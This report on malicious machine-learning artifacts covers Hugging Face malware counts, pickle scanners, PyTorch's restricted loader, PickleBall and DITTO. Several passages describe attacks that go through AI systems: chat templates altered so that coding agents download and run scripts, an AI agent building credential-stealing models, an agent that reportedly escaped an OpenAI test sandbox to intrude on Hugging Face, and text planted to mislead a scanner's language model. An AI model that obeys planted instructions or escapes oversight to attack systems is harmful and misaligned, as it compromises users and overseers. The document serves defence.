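Automated code checkers don't reduce the reading by much. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in Python, on the Hugging Face repositories. About 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers routinely use to test their assumptions. A user who followed up every finding would spend most of the time on harmless lines.

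Reading everything in the repository may not be enough either. In the attack that Pluto Security described, the model's repository held only an odd entry in `config.json`, and the harmful code was in a different repository. A reader would have had to know that this private setting could make Transformers download and import a kernel, and a user with the remote-code flag off would have had no reason to look.

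It is harder to decide how often to read the code, because authors can change a repository at any time. A user who agrees to run a repository's code is agreeing to whatever it contains on the day of the load, unless they *pin a revision*, which means specifying one exact saved version. Even the link in the Diffusers error message leads to the latest version of the file, which may not be the one the user is about to load.

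Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw in Transformers that let the code change after the user had agreed to run it. In some cases the library checked one version of a repository and then fetched a newer version of the Python file. It printed a warning advising the user to check the new file for malicious code, but ran the file anyway, so the user had no chance to refuse. The warning would still be useful to someone investigating an attack afterwards.

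Some users also seem not to know what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions about remote-code flags on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums. Some people thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others confused it with pinning a revision. The study sampled people who discussed the flag online, often because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how common these mistakes are among all users.

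Many of the discussions were about models that failed to load or services that didn't pass the flag on correctly. Users can easily mistake the flag for a repair, because the error message gives the setting that will make the model load. Once the setting is in a shared script, everyone who runs the script gives the same consent, probably without noticing.

The argument for asking the user first is sound when the user refuses the code, but much weaker when the user approves it. Someone who sees the prompt in the middle of other work is unlikely to read the code closely enough to give informed consent. A team has a better chance if one person with the right skills reads the code, pins the revision and records the decision, and the others load only that version. The reviewer then has to read the code again only when the team wants an update, though a mistake in the review would affect everyone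 who relied on it.

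## Malicious artifacts found on public hubs

Published counts of dangerous artifacts on Hugging Face range from five repositories to 352,000 "issues". The searches covered different files at different times, but the main reason for the spread is that they counted different things. Headlines often mix three labels:

- *Able to run code* means that loading or using the artifact can run code that came with it, whatever that code does. Pickle files fit this label, and so do models that need their own Python files.
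- *Flagged as suspicious* means that a scanner found something its rules warn about, such as a function that can start other programs.
- *Shown to be malicious* means that someone examined the payload and found that it does harm, for example by stealing passwords.

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* describes a scan of more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face, of which 3,354 used functions that can run arbitrary code when the model is loaded or used. The company pointed to only a few as likely attacks, including uploads under a name that imitated Meta's. It also described a model with a Keras Lambda layer that downloaded and ran a program.

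PointGuard AI's *Hugging Face Has Become a Malware Magnet* cites a Forbes story for "over 3,000 instances of malicious models". That number may well come from the count of 3,354 models that could run code, although PointGuard AI credits several security firms. If so, models counted because they could run code were reported as malicious.

### Counts by label

Zhao and colleagues give figures for all three labels from a single collection. Their detection tool ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and checked 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets.

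More than 55% of the model formats the researchers counted were pickle-based, and so could run code. The tool then found 4,639 uses of risky functions. About 91% of these were `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but the researchers found no case of this.

The tool traced how data moved through the suspicious code, for instance from a function that reads system information to one that sends data over the network. It also searched for known attack patterns, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset loading scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a variant and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

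About one model in 7,800 was malicious. The rate for datasets was one in 19,600, but only 6,578 datasets had a loading script, and about one in 730 of those was malicious. Running a stranger's script in 2024 was therefore riskier than the overall dataset rate suggests.

Even these hundred artifacts include some proofs of concept, which researchers upload to demonstrate that an attack works. These can be hard to tell apart from real attacks. An account called star23 published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings against downloading them, but loading one opened a *reverse shell*, a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's machine. The connections led to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Other cases were much clearer, such as a dataset script that sent Chrome's saved passwords and cookies to a remote server.

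The study could not cover private repositories or the roughly 55,000 models with restricted access. For models, the tool examined pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files, so it would have missed an attack in a model's separate Python code or in a chat template. It could also have missed an attack that used only functions not on the researchers' list.

The much larger figure comes from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per affected model. If each of these models had its own repository, the scanner flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it covered.

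Protect AI treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe, whatever its intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible policy for a scanner, but "flagged" often means little more than "able to run code". The company didn't publish a count of models it had confirmed as malicious. JFrog (2025) complained that existing scanners had a "staggering rate of false positives", though it was promoting its own scanner.

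A rough calculation suggests that few of the flagged models are malicious. If malicious models were as common in those 1.41 million repositories as Zhao and colleagues found, there would be about 180. Even if the scanner caught every one, only about one flagged model in 280 would be malicious. The true share may be higher, since the 2024 study will have missed some attacks.

Protect AI's figures have gaps of their own. They cover models but not datasets, and the scanner did not yet support every model format.

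The most recent count, from the Malspark project's scan of 26 November 2026, is also the smallest. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among the nearly 3.3 million on Hugging Face, and all five held GGUF models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310. That is probably the better denominator, and it makes the rate about one in 45,000 instead of one in 650,000.

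| Label | Found | Searched | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to run code | 3,354 models | Over 400,000 models | Protect AI, undated |
| Able to run code | 36,697 repositories with custom code | 2,107,935 repositories | Siddiq and colleagues |
| Flagged | 4,639 uses of risky functions | 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets | Zhao and colleagues |
| Flagged | 51,700 models with 352,000 issues | 1.41 million repositories | Protect AI, April 2025 |
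| Malicious | 91 models | 705,991 models | Zhao and colleagues |
| Malicious | 9 loading scripts | 176,386 datasets | Zhao and colleagues |
| Malicious | 5 repositories | 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 with GGUF models | Düzgün |

The drop from 91 malicious models to five doesn't mean Hugging Face became safer. Düzgün describes attacks that use altered chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files, so the count of five probably leaves out malicious pickles and Python code. It also includes only repositories still online that day, and Hugging Face had taken down other malicious models earlier in the autumn.

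*Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, small web apps hosted on the site, that advertised fake cheats for computer games. These don't belong in the table because they were bait for people looking for cheats, not artifacts that run code when a library loads them. Attackers also use the hub just for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets.

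### Downloads and infections

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims". The five models had 2,428 downloads, but Düzgün notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so at most 2,428 users were affected.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists 1,946 downloads in total for two of the poisoned models, both published by an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that unpacked and started the program. The number of infected computers is probably much lower than the number of downloads, because downloading a model did not by itself start the program.

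Anyone who had downloaded a model before that date had the hidden program but nothing to start it. Later users still had to copy the command and run it on a Windows machine. The other three models, with 482 downloads, targeted coding agents that can run commands. When a user typed "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script. None of the five models ran code simply by being loaded.

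Download counts can also be false. Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer examined a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads and concluded that the number might have been inflated. Most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated. A high count makes a repository look trustworthy, so an attacker has a reason to inflate it.

Download counts can also understate infections. If a company downloads a malicious model once and copies it to fifty servers, the hub records one download. Without evidence from the machines, a download count isn't a reliable estimate of infections.

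### From proofs of concept to real attacks

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face models with malformed pickle files. Each pickle began with a payload that opened a reverse shell. The data after the payload was damaged, so loading would fail, but only after the payload had run. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe.

ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a technique than an attack on particular people. The models' packaging supports this, since PyTorch's normal load function couldn't open the archives as published. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed its scanner to handle damaged pickles. The case is good evidence that the method works, but there is no sign that the models harmed anyone.

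Other pickles on the site carried working malware. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the victim's computer.

Evidence of actual victims is rarer. Some of the best comes from a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026, in which an attacker offered fake models that looked like small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of language models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the findings, reports 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total.

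The most popular of these repositories, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. If a user loaded it with `trust_remote_code` on, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. The script also removed competing miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, according to Antipov. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The payments and mining activity show that the code ran on somebody's computers, which the 28,412 downloads alone do not prove. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged the model.

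Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the campaign's first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. At the end of October, a copy of the main fake was still available from another account.

An attack the following month had no known victims but shows how easily someone can produce malicious models. JFrog described it on 24 November in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for carrying out attacks, had built, uploaded and tested the models. The person directing it is unknown.

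The first model posed as a version of Llama, Meta's language model. It could run its payload through two malicious pickles, Python files that needed the remote-code flag, or a chat template designed to escape its sandbox. The payload looked for passwords and keys in the settings of the machine that loaded it, then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine, probably as a test. It published the agent's API key and database password, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. Five hours later, the same account published a second model. It contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

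Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, all of them part of the attack. Only two were the credential-stealing models. Nine were malformed repositories for testing how a loader behaved, and the other two appear from their names to have been for stolen data.

The most serious confirmed case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the company, a malicious dataset ran code through both a loader that accepted remote code and a template in a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face had removed loading scripts from its public `datasets` library a year earlier.

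The attacker reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not know at the time which AI model was behind the attack. Elastic, a security company, later wrote that the agent had escaped from an OpenAI research sandbox, and SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports the same.

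Protect AI and Düzgün counted only models, so the only figure for malicious datasets comes from the 2024 study. Hugging Face now hosts several times as many datasets as it did then.

### Attacks inside teams

All these counts come from a public hub, where outside researchers can download and examine the files. Nobody has published a comparable count for shared drives, chat attachments or company storage. A company that found a malicious checkpoint on its own drive might never report it.

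The closest known case occurred at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The company dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed in October that the intern had maliciously interfered with a team's model training that summer. Wu (2024) cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources and used a weakness connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models.

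If that is right, the attack came through artifacts that colleagues trusted. But Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* treats the Hugging Face route as an online rumour. ByteDance confirmed the sabotage but called the rumoured losses of tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. The case is good evidence that an insider may attack a team's training work, but much weaker evidence about how the code got in.

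None of these incident reports mentions an attack through a saved Datalab folder, but people probably share most such folders privately. The 2024 study could also have missed a malicious folder posted publicly beside a dataset, because it checked datasets for malicious loading scripts but not for pickles.

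## Checking a file before or during loading: scanners and restricted loaders

A *scanner* examines an artifact before anyone loads it and reports whether it looks dangerous. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between implementations of the pickle machine, describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection for pickled models. A *restricted loader* runs the pickle machine during loading but blocks any import or call outside an approved set.

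Many scanners use a *denylist*, which forbids the functions on it and permits all others. They miss any dangerous function that their developers didn't list, and Python and its libraries contain many functions that can start a program, read a file or open a connection. Restricted loaders use an *allowlist*, which permits only the functions on it. This blocks unfamiliar functions, including harmless ones, so the typical error of a restricted loader is to refuse a safe file.

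A small restricted loader takes only a few lines, because Python lets programmers replace `find_class`, the method that handles imports:

```python
import io
import pickle

ALLOWED = {("collections", "OrderedDict")}

class RestrictedLoader(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) not in ALLOWED:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} is not allowed")
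        return super().find_class(module, name)

result = RestrictedLoader(io.BytesIO(data)).load()
```

If `data` is the pickle that printed a greeting earlier, this loader stops with the message "builtins.print is not allowed". The greeting never appears, because the import comes before the call. But the loader also rejects a pickle containing only a date, because `datetime.date` isn't on the list. The programmer can add it, but must decide for each new entry whether it is safe with any arguments a file might supply.

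Some functions don't belong on either list. Many legitimate models use `getattr`, for example, but an attack could use it too, so a tool that checks only the function's name will either reject those models or accept the attack.

### PyTorch's `weights_only` loader

The restricted loader that most people in machine learning will encounter is PyTorch's, which `torch.load` uses when called with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch added this setting in version 1.13. According to its documentation, the setting has been the default since version 2.6, unless the caller supplies their own pickle module.

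Qin and colleagues reproduce the allowlist from version 2.13. It consists mostly of number types, classes that hold raw numbers and functions that rebuild tensors, plus a few ordinary containers such as `set` and `OrderedDict`. The pickle machine still carries out the instructions in the pickle file, but they can import only what is on the list.

*BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by PyTorch maintainer mikaylagawarecki, told developers how the new default would affect loading. Files that hold a plain dictionary of tensors, the recommended way to save a model, would load as before. Files that hold a complete model object would fail, and the notice told users to set `weights_only=False` to load them. For NumPy arrays and various other objects, users could add specific functions or classes to the allowlist, with help from the error message.

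Setting `weights_only=False` is much riskier than adding a class to the allowlist. It takes less typing, but it removes the restriction altogether, while an allowlist entry permits only the class it names.

Kellas and colleagues estimated how often users face this choice. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle, and listed the imports in 1,426 of them without loading the files. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function or class outside the default allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

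A library can turn off restricted loading without the user changing any setting. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns off `weights_only` in its own load function because its models need more than the allowlist permits. One of these models, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads it the way its documentation recommends gets an unrestricted load. Kellas and colleagues reviewed the model by hand and found it harmless, but the same function would also load a malicious file without restriction.

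#### Flaws in the loader

The restriction has failed at least twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) rates it critical and credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and also made the setting the default, so the flaw exposed the more careful users, who had chosen the setting in an older version and had good reason to think they were safe.

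The later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader didn't properly check some pickle instructions or the information describing stored numbers. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The bug was in how the loader carried out instructions, so a shorter allowlist probably would not have prevented it.

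PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed that flaw, but in June 2026 the security tracker for Debian, a widely used Linux system, still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases as vulnerable (*CVE-2026-24747*). Someone who installs PyTorch through Debian may have the safer default but not the fix.

### Deriving an allowlist from a library's source code

PyTorch's allowlist is short because it has to be safe for everyone who uses PyTorch. Users of the flair library need some extra classes that nobody else needs. Kellas and colleagues therefore built PickleBall, which creates a separate allowlist for each library by analyzing that library's source code.

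The user tells PickleBall which class the file should contain. PickleBall puts that class in a queue and then applies one of two rules to each class it takes out:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function that the method returns and permits files to import it and call it. It then queues the types of that function's arguments and of any saved state.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits files to import the class. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.

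No class enters the queue twice, so the process ends.

The invented library from the explanation of `__reduce__` is an example. Its `Model` class has a `weights` attribute, which is a `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so files may import `Model`, and `Tensor` is added to the queue. The `__reduce__` method of `Tensor` returns `read_weights_to_tensor`, so files may import and call that function. Its argument is only text, so the queue is now empty. A payload that needs `os.system` can't run, because nothing in a legitimate `Model` uses that function.

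PickleBall keeps separate lists for imports and calls because models need many classes but few functions. For YOLOv11, a family of models that find objects in images, it permitted 1,816 imports and 61 calls. The YOLOv11 models in the test used only 63 imports and 11 calls, some of which weren't on the lists. The lists therefore permit much more than an ideal policy would, but far less than ordinary pickle does.

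They can also be too strict. Python programs may add attributes to an object after creating it, and reading the class definition won't reveal them. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the object and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Many models contain leftover training details that aren't needed for predictions, and those models still work.

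Creating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and they need to be recreated only when the library changes. Loading a model took a median of 1.75% longer than with Python's slower version of the pickle machine, so the slowdown would be greater for someone switching from the usual C version. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries they tested, because their analysis program couldn't handle some of it.

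### Four tools on the same models

To compare PickleBall with other defenses, Kellas and colleagues collected 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. They tested `weights_only` and two scanners. ModelScan, from Protect AI, checks a file against a denylist without running it. ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the file and monitors the system calls made during loading.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Benign models flagged or refused, of 252 |
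|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

One sentence in the paper says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but the results table lists 16.

The errors are what one would expect from the two kinds of list. Of the models that ModelScan missed, five used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three brought in more content during loading, which a scanner that reads only the original file can't examine. The last had a payload after the point where ModelScan stopped reading, although an ordinary load wouldn't have reached it either.

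ModelTracer looked for only four kinds of request, covering starting programs, opening network connections and changing file permissions, so it missed payloads that read or altered files. It also has to load a file to check it, which runs any payload inside, so it should be used only on an isolated machine.

The refusal rates for the two loaders need more care, because they depend heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. `weights_only` refused every model from four libraries and none from the other twelve:

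| Library | Models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other eleven | 149 | 149 | 149 |

Both loaders work without trouble on the sample's 76 sentence_transformers models. On YOLOv11 models, `weights_only` is useless unless the user changes the allowlist, and PickleBall fails more than half the time. PickleBall would have looked considerably better if the sample had contained half as many YOLOv11 models.

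The researchers also looked for libraries that define their own model classes, since these are most likely to need unusual imports. That probably explains why `weights_only` blocked 37.7% of the models in this sample but caused problems in only 15.4% of the repositories in the wider sample.

Many of the YOLO refusals happened because the files referred to some classes by a shortened name, while PickleBall's list had the full one. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly, but when the researchers used them, they opened another pickle that needed something PickleBall hadn't permitted.

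### Looking at how a file uses a function

A scanner could avoid many false alarms by checking how a file uses `getattr`, not just whether `getattr` appears. Qin and colleagues built DITTO to do this after examining how existing scanners treated harmless files.

They started with 706 pickle files that they had inspected by hand and found benign. PickleScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. The 706 files included all 21 of the popular recent pickles in their study that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were versions of YOLO models that used `getattr` in an ordinary way. Including these already flagged files raised PickleScan's false positive rate only slightly. Without them, it flagged 156 of 685 files, or 22.8%.

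Hugging Face also has a milder label, "caution", which it had given to 2,998 of the 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result, or about a third. People will reasonably stop paying attention to a warning that appears so often.

DITTO lets the normal load function, such as `torch.load`, find the pickle inside the file. Scanners often use their own code to open archives instead, and may fail on a file that the real loader can open. DITTO intercepts the pickle before it runs and simulates the pickle machine. It carries out routine instructions, but when an instruction would import, call or change something sensitive, it creates a placeholder and records the attempted operation.

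The full record can contain thousands of steps, so DITTO keeps only those that lead to a sensitive operation. A language model then uses these steps to classify the file as likely benign or likely malicious, and gives reasons.

In a YOLO model, for example, the record shows `getattr` fetching the `forward` method from part of the model, which is normal. In one malicious file, DITTO cut 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file importing `eval` and using it to run a string of code.

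Qin and colleagues then compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed, of 1,051 | False-alarm rate | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

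ModelScan's error rates are modest, but they exclude the fifth of the files that it couldn't analyse. Fickling, an analysis tool from the security company Trail of Bits, flags almost any real model because its allowlist contains only a handful of built-in types.

DITTO's 0.7% false-alarm rate is an average of about seven false alarms per run over three runs. The researchers looked at all 20 alarms. In 13 cases, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the language model correctly described the file's behavior as normal but still classified it as malicious.

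DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors. With GPT-4.1 nano, it raised three false alarms and missed 24 malicious files, about a quarter of the total. Those 24 were demonstrations that did something trivial, such as using a system command to print a message. Classifying them as harmless was arguably correct, but someone deciding whether to load a file needs to know that it runs system commands.

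Attackers can also target the language model by putting text in the file to mislead it. Qin and colleagues tried this in one preliminary test, and DITTO still caught the payload, but one test is very little evidence on a problem that affects language models generally. DITTO saves the recorded steps, so a person can check them without relying on the model's verdict.

DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners. The delay is negligible for one download but adds up for a hub that scans many files. If the language model it uses is hosted remotely, DITTO also sends details of the file to another company, which may make it unsuitable for confidential work.

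### Learning from the mix of instructions

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner that is designed to detect malicious pickle files without using lists of functions. It calculates what share of a pickle each type of instruction makes up, and a standard classifier uses those shares to decide whether the file is malicious. The scanner ignores function names and takes less than a millisecond per file.

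They trained it on 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. On files held back from that collection, their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the benign ones. On the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled, the same approach caught 93.0% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39.2% of the benign ones.

Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless report that SafePickle beat PickleBall on that collection, with an F1 score of 81.22 against 76.09. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The standard formula gives about 76 for PickleBall's rates but only about 59 for SafePickle's, so the two reported scores don't seem to be comparable. PickleBall blocked every malicious file and passed 79.8% of the benign ones, and both rates are better than SafePickle's.

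Their results for other scanners are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in this collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6.3% of nearly the same files. The most likely explanation is that the two teams ran the scanner differently or counted different things as alarms, and a false-alarm rate means little without those details.

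SafePickle did catch nine specially packaged files that the other scanners couldn't open and, in a separate test, all five samples of real malware. These results are useful, but the sharp rise in false alarms suggests that the classifier learned more about its own training files than about malicious pickles in general.

### What a "Safe" label on Hugging Face covers

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with the attacks they had found against Keras and skops. With the company's permission, they uploaded files containing the attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. Each attack opened a command shell, and they didn't disguise any of them. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with harmless Lambda layers, malicious Lambda layers and no Lambda layers.

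| File | Malicious? | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, named function that isn't a layer | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, misuse of internal functions | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras, older HDF5 file | Yes | Unsafe |
| skops, access to methods | Yes | **Safe** |
| skops, operator functions | Yes | **Safe** |
| skops, pickle loaded for a model card | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | Unsafe |
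| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (two formats) | No | **Unsafe** |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (two formats) | No | Safe |

Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any of its scanners. This helped with the first file in the table, which only Protect AI's scanner caught. Protect AI had added a rule for that kind of attack after the flaw became public, so the result shows the value of quick updates more than an ability to recognise new attacks. Showing the most severe result also meant that one scanner's mistake about harmless Lambda layers got the whole file labelled "Unsafe".

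The two skops files passed because none of the scanners supported the format. JFrog's scanner returned "not a model", Protect AI's returned "No issue", and the site combined these into "Safe". A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. Hugging Face may have changed this since the test, but the same problem can arise on any site that treats the absence of a warning as a sign that a file is safe. A team that uses scanners should find out which formats each one supports, and treat an unsupported file or a failed scan as unchecked.

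### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a team scans 10,000 files with a scanner that is certain to catch the only malicious one. That rate of malicious files is close to the rate of about one in 7,800 that Zhao and colleagues found among Hugging Face models. Any false alarms would come from the other 9,999 files.

| | False-alarm rate of 25.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 1 | 1 |
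| False alarms | 2,510 | 70 |
| Chance that a flagged file is malicious | 1 in 2,511 (0.04%) | 1 in 71 (1.4%) |
| Time to review every alarm, at ten minutes each | About 420 hours | About 12 hours |

The first rate is PickleScan's on the 706 benign files, and the second is DITTO's. At the higher rate, reviewing the alarms would take one person more than ten working weeks, and a team would almost certainly give up or start dismissing them unchecked. At the lower rate, the review would take a day and a half, though 70 of the 71 alarms would still be false.

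The general formula is:

```
chance that a flagged file is malicious = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)
```

Here `p` is the share of files that are malicious, `s` is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and `f` is the false-alarm rate. With one malicious file in 10,000, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if `f` is below about 0.01%. No test described here had enough benign files to measure a rate that low. Even if DITTO had raised no false alarms on its 959 benign files, the true rate could still have been 0.3%.

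An alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect the file. If one file in 100 were malicious, as might be true of uploads from new accounts that imitate a famous company, about 59% of alarms from a scanner with DITTO's rates would be correct. Teams can therefore use a scanner more effectively by considering where a flagged file came from before deciding how closely to examine it.

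A clean result also looks more impressive than it is, because few files are malicious to begin with. ModelScan missed about one malicious model in nine in the PickleBall test. If a file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious before the scan, passing a scanner with the same error rates lowers that to roughly 1 in 88,000. That is a useful reduction, by a factor of almost nine, but most of the safety comes from the low starting risk.

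### Whether the results apply to new attacks

PickleBall, `weights_only` and DITTO all missed no malicious files in these tests, but the tests were not fully independent. Of the 92 malicious files in DITTO's test, 83 came from the 84-file collection that Kellas and colleagues had used. Qin and colleagues found that the remaining file in that collection was harmless and moved it to the benign group. They made the other nine malicious files themselves, to represent weaknesses that DITTO was designed to address.

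The collection is also limited because researchers originally found most of the shared files on Hugging Face by using scanners, so an attack that no scanner could detect had little chance of being included.

Even if the 92 files were a random sample of all attacks, a scanner that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, and future attackers won't pick their methods at random. Several of these scanners are free to download, so an attacker can test a file privately and publish it only once it passes. A denylist is especially weak against this because the attacker needs only one useful function that isn't on the list. SafePickle has a similar problem because an attacker who knows what the classifier measures can try to make a malicious file resemble an ordinary one. Ohayon and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

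The results for restricted loaders should carry over better to files outside the test. A new payload still has to import and call something, and the loader will refuse anything outside the allowlist, even if it has never been used in an attack.

A restricted loader can still fail in two ways. It may contain a bug, as PyTorch's did in both flaws described above, or an attacker may find a harmful way to combine allowed functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall can't rule out the second. They know of no such attack on PickleBall or `weights_only`, though earlier researchers bypassed restricted loaders that were written less carefully.

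Ohayon and colleagues also object that PickleBall relies on the library's source code being trustworthy. If an attacker has tampered with the library, PickleBall may put the attacker's functions on the allowlist. This is true but adds little danger, because anyone who imports a tampered library is already running the attacker's code.

A restricted loader in an up-to-date version of PyTorch is therefore the better default, with scanners kept for files that the loader refuses. Scanning is most useful for those files because the alternative is usually to turn off the restriction and load them unchecked. A team could also review the refused imports and permit only those it understands. Just 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals in the survey of popular repositories, so the review is manageable for someone who knows the libraries.

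None of these pickle tools protects against a hostile chat template or a Python file that runs with the user's permission. They also work only where someone has set them up. `Datalab.load` calls Python's ordinary `pickle.load`, so PyTorch's safer default doesn't protect the photo audit. PickleBall's method might suit it well, since the expected class is always `Datalab` and the source code is public, but Kellas and colleagues didn't test Cleanlab. For now, a recipient could run a scanner on `datalab.pkl` before loading the folder. If the scanner flagged the file, that would be a good reason to ask the sender what the file needs, but a clean result wouldn't rule out tampering.

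## Knowing the source and limiting the damage: signatures and isolation

Scanners and restricted loaders check an artifact's contents. A recipient can also check its *provenance* (who made it and whether anyone has changed it since) or load it in *isolation*, where its code can't reach much. Neither method changes the file, so both work with any format, including the pickle in a Datalab folder.

### Hashes and pinned versions

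A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing file.

For the photo audit, the sender could calculate the hash of `datalab.pkl` after saving it and post the result in the team chat. Her colleague would do the same with the downloaded file and compare the two:

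```python
import hashlib

with open("photo_audit/datalab.pkl", "rb") as file:
    print(hashlib.file_digest(file, "sha256").hexdigest())
```

This code reads the bytes without unpickling them, so it can't trigger a payload. If the hashes match, the colleague has the file she hashed.

The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) presents a library that checks a model's hash before unpickling it, and points out that an attacker who replaces both the file and its recorded hash can make them match. A hash stored beside the file on a shared drive therefore protects poorly against someone who can write to that drive. A hash in the chat is better, because the attacker would have to change the message too.

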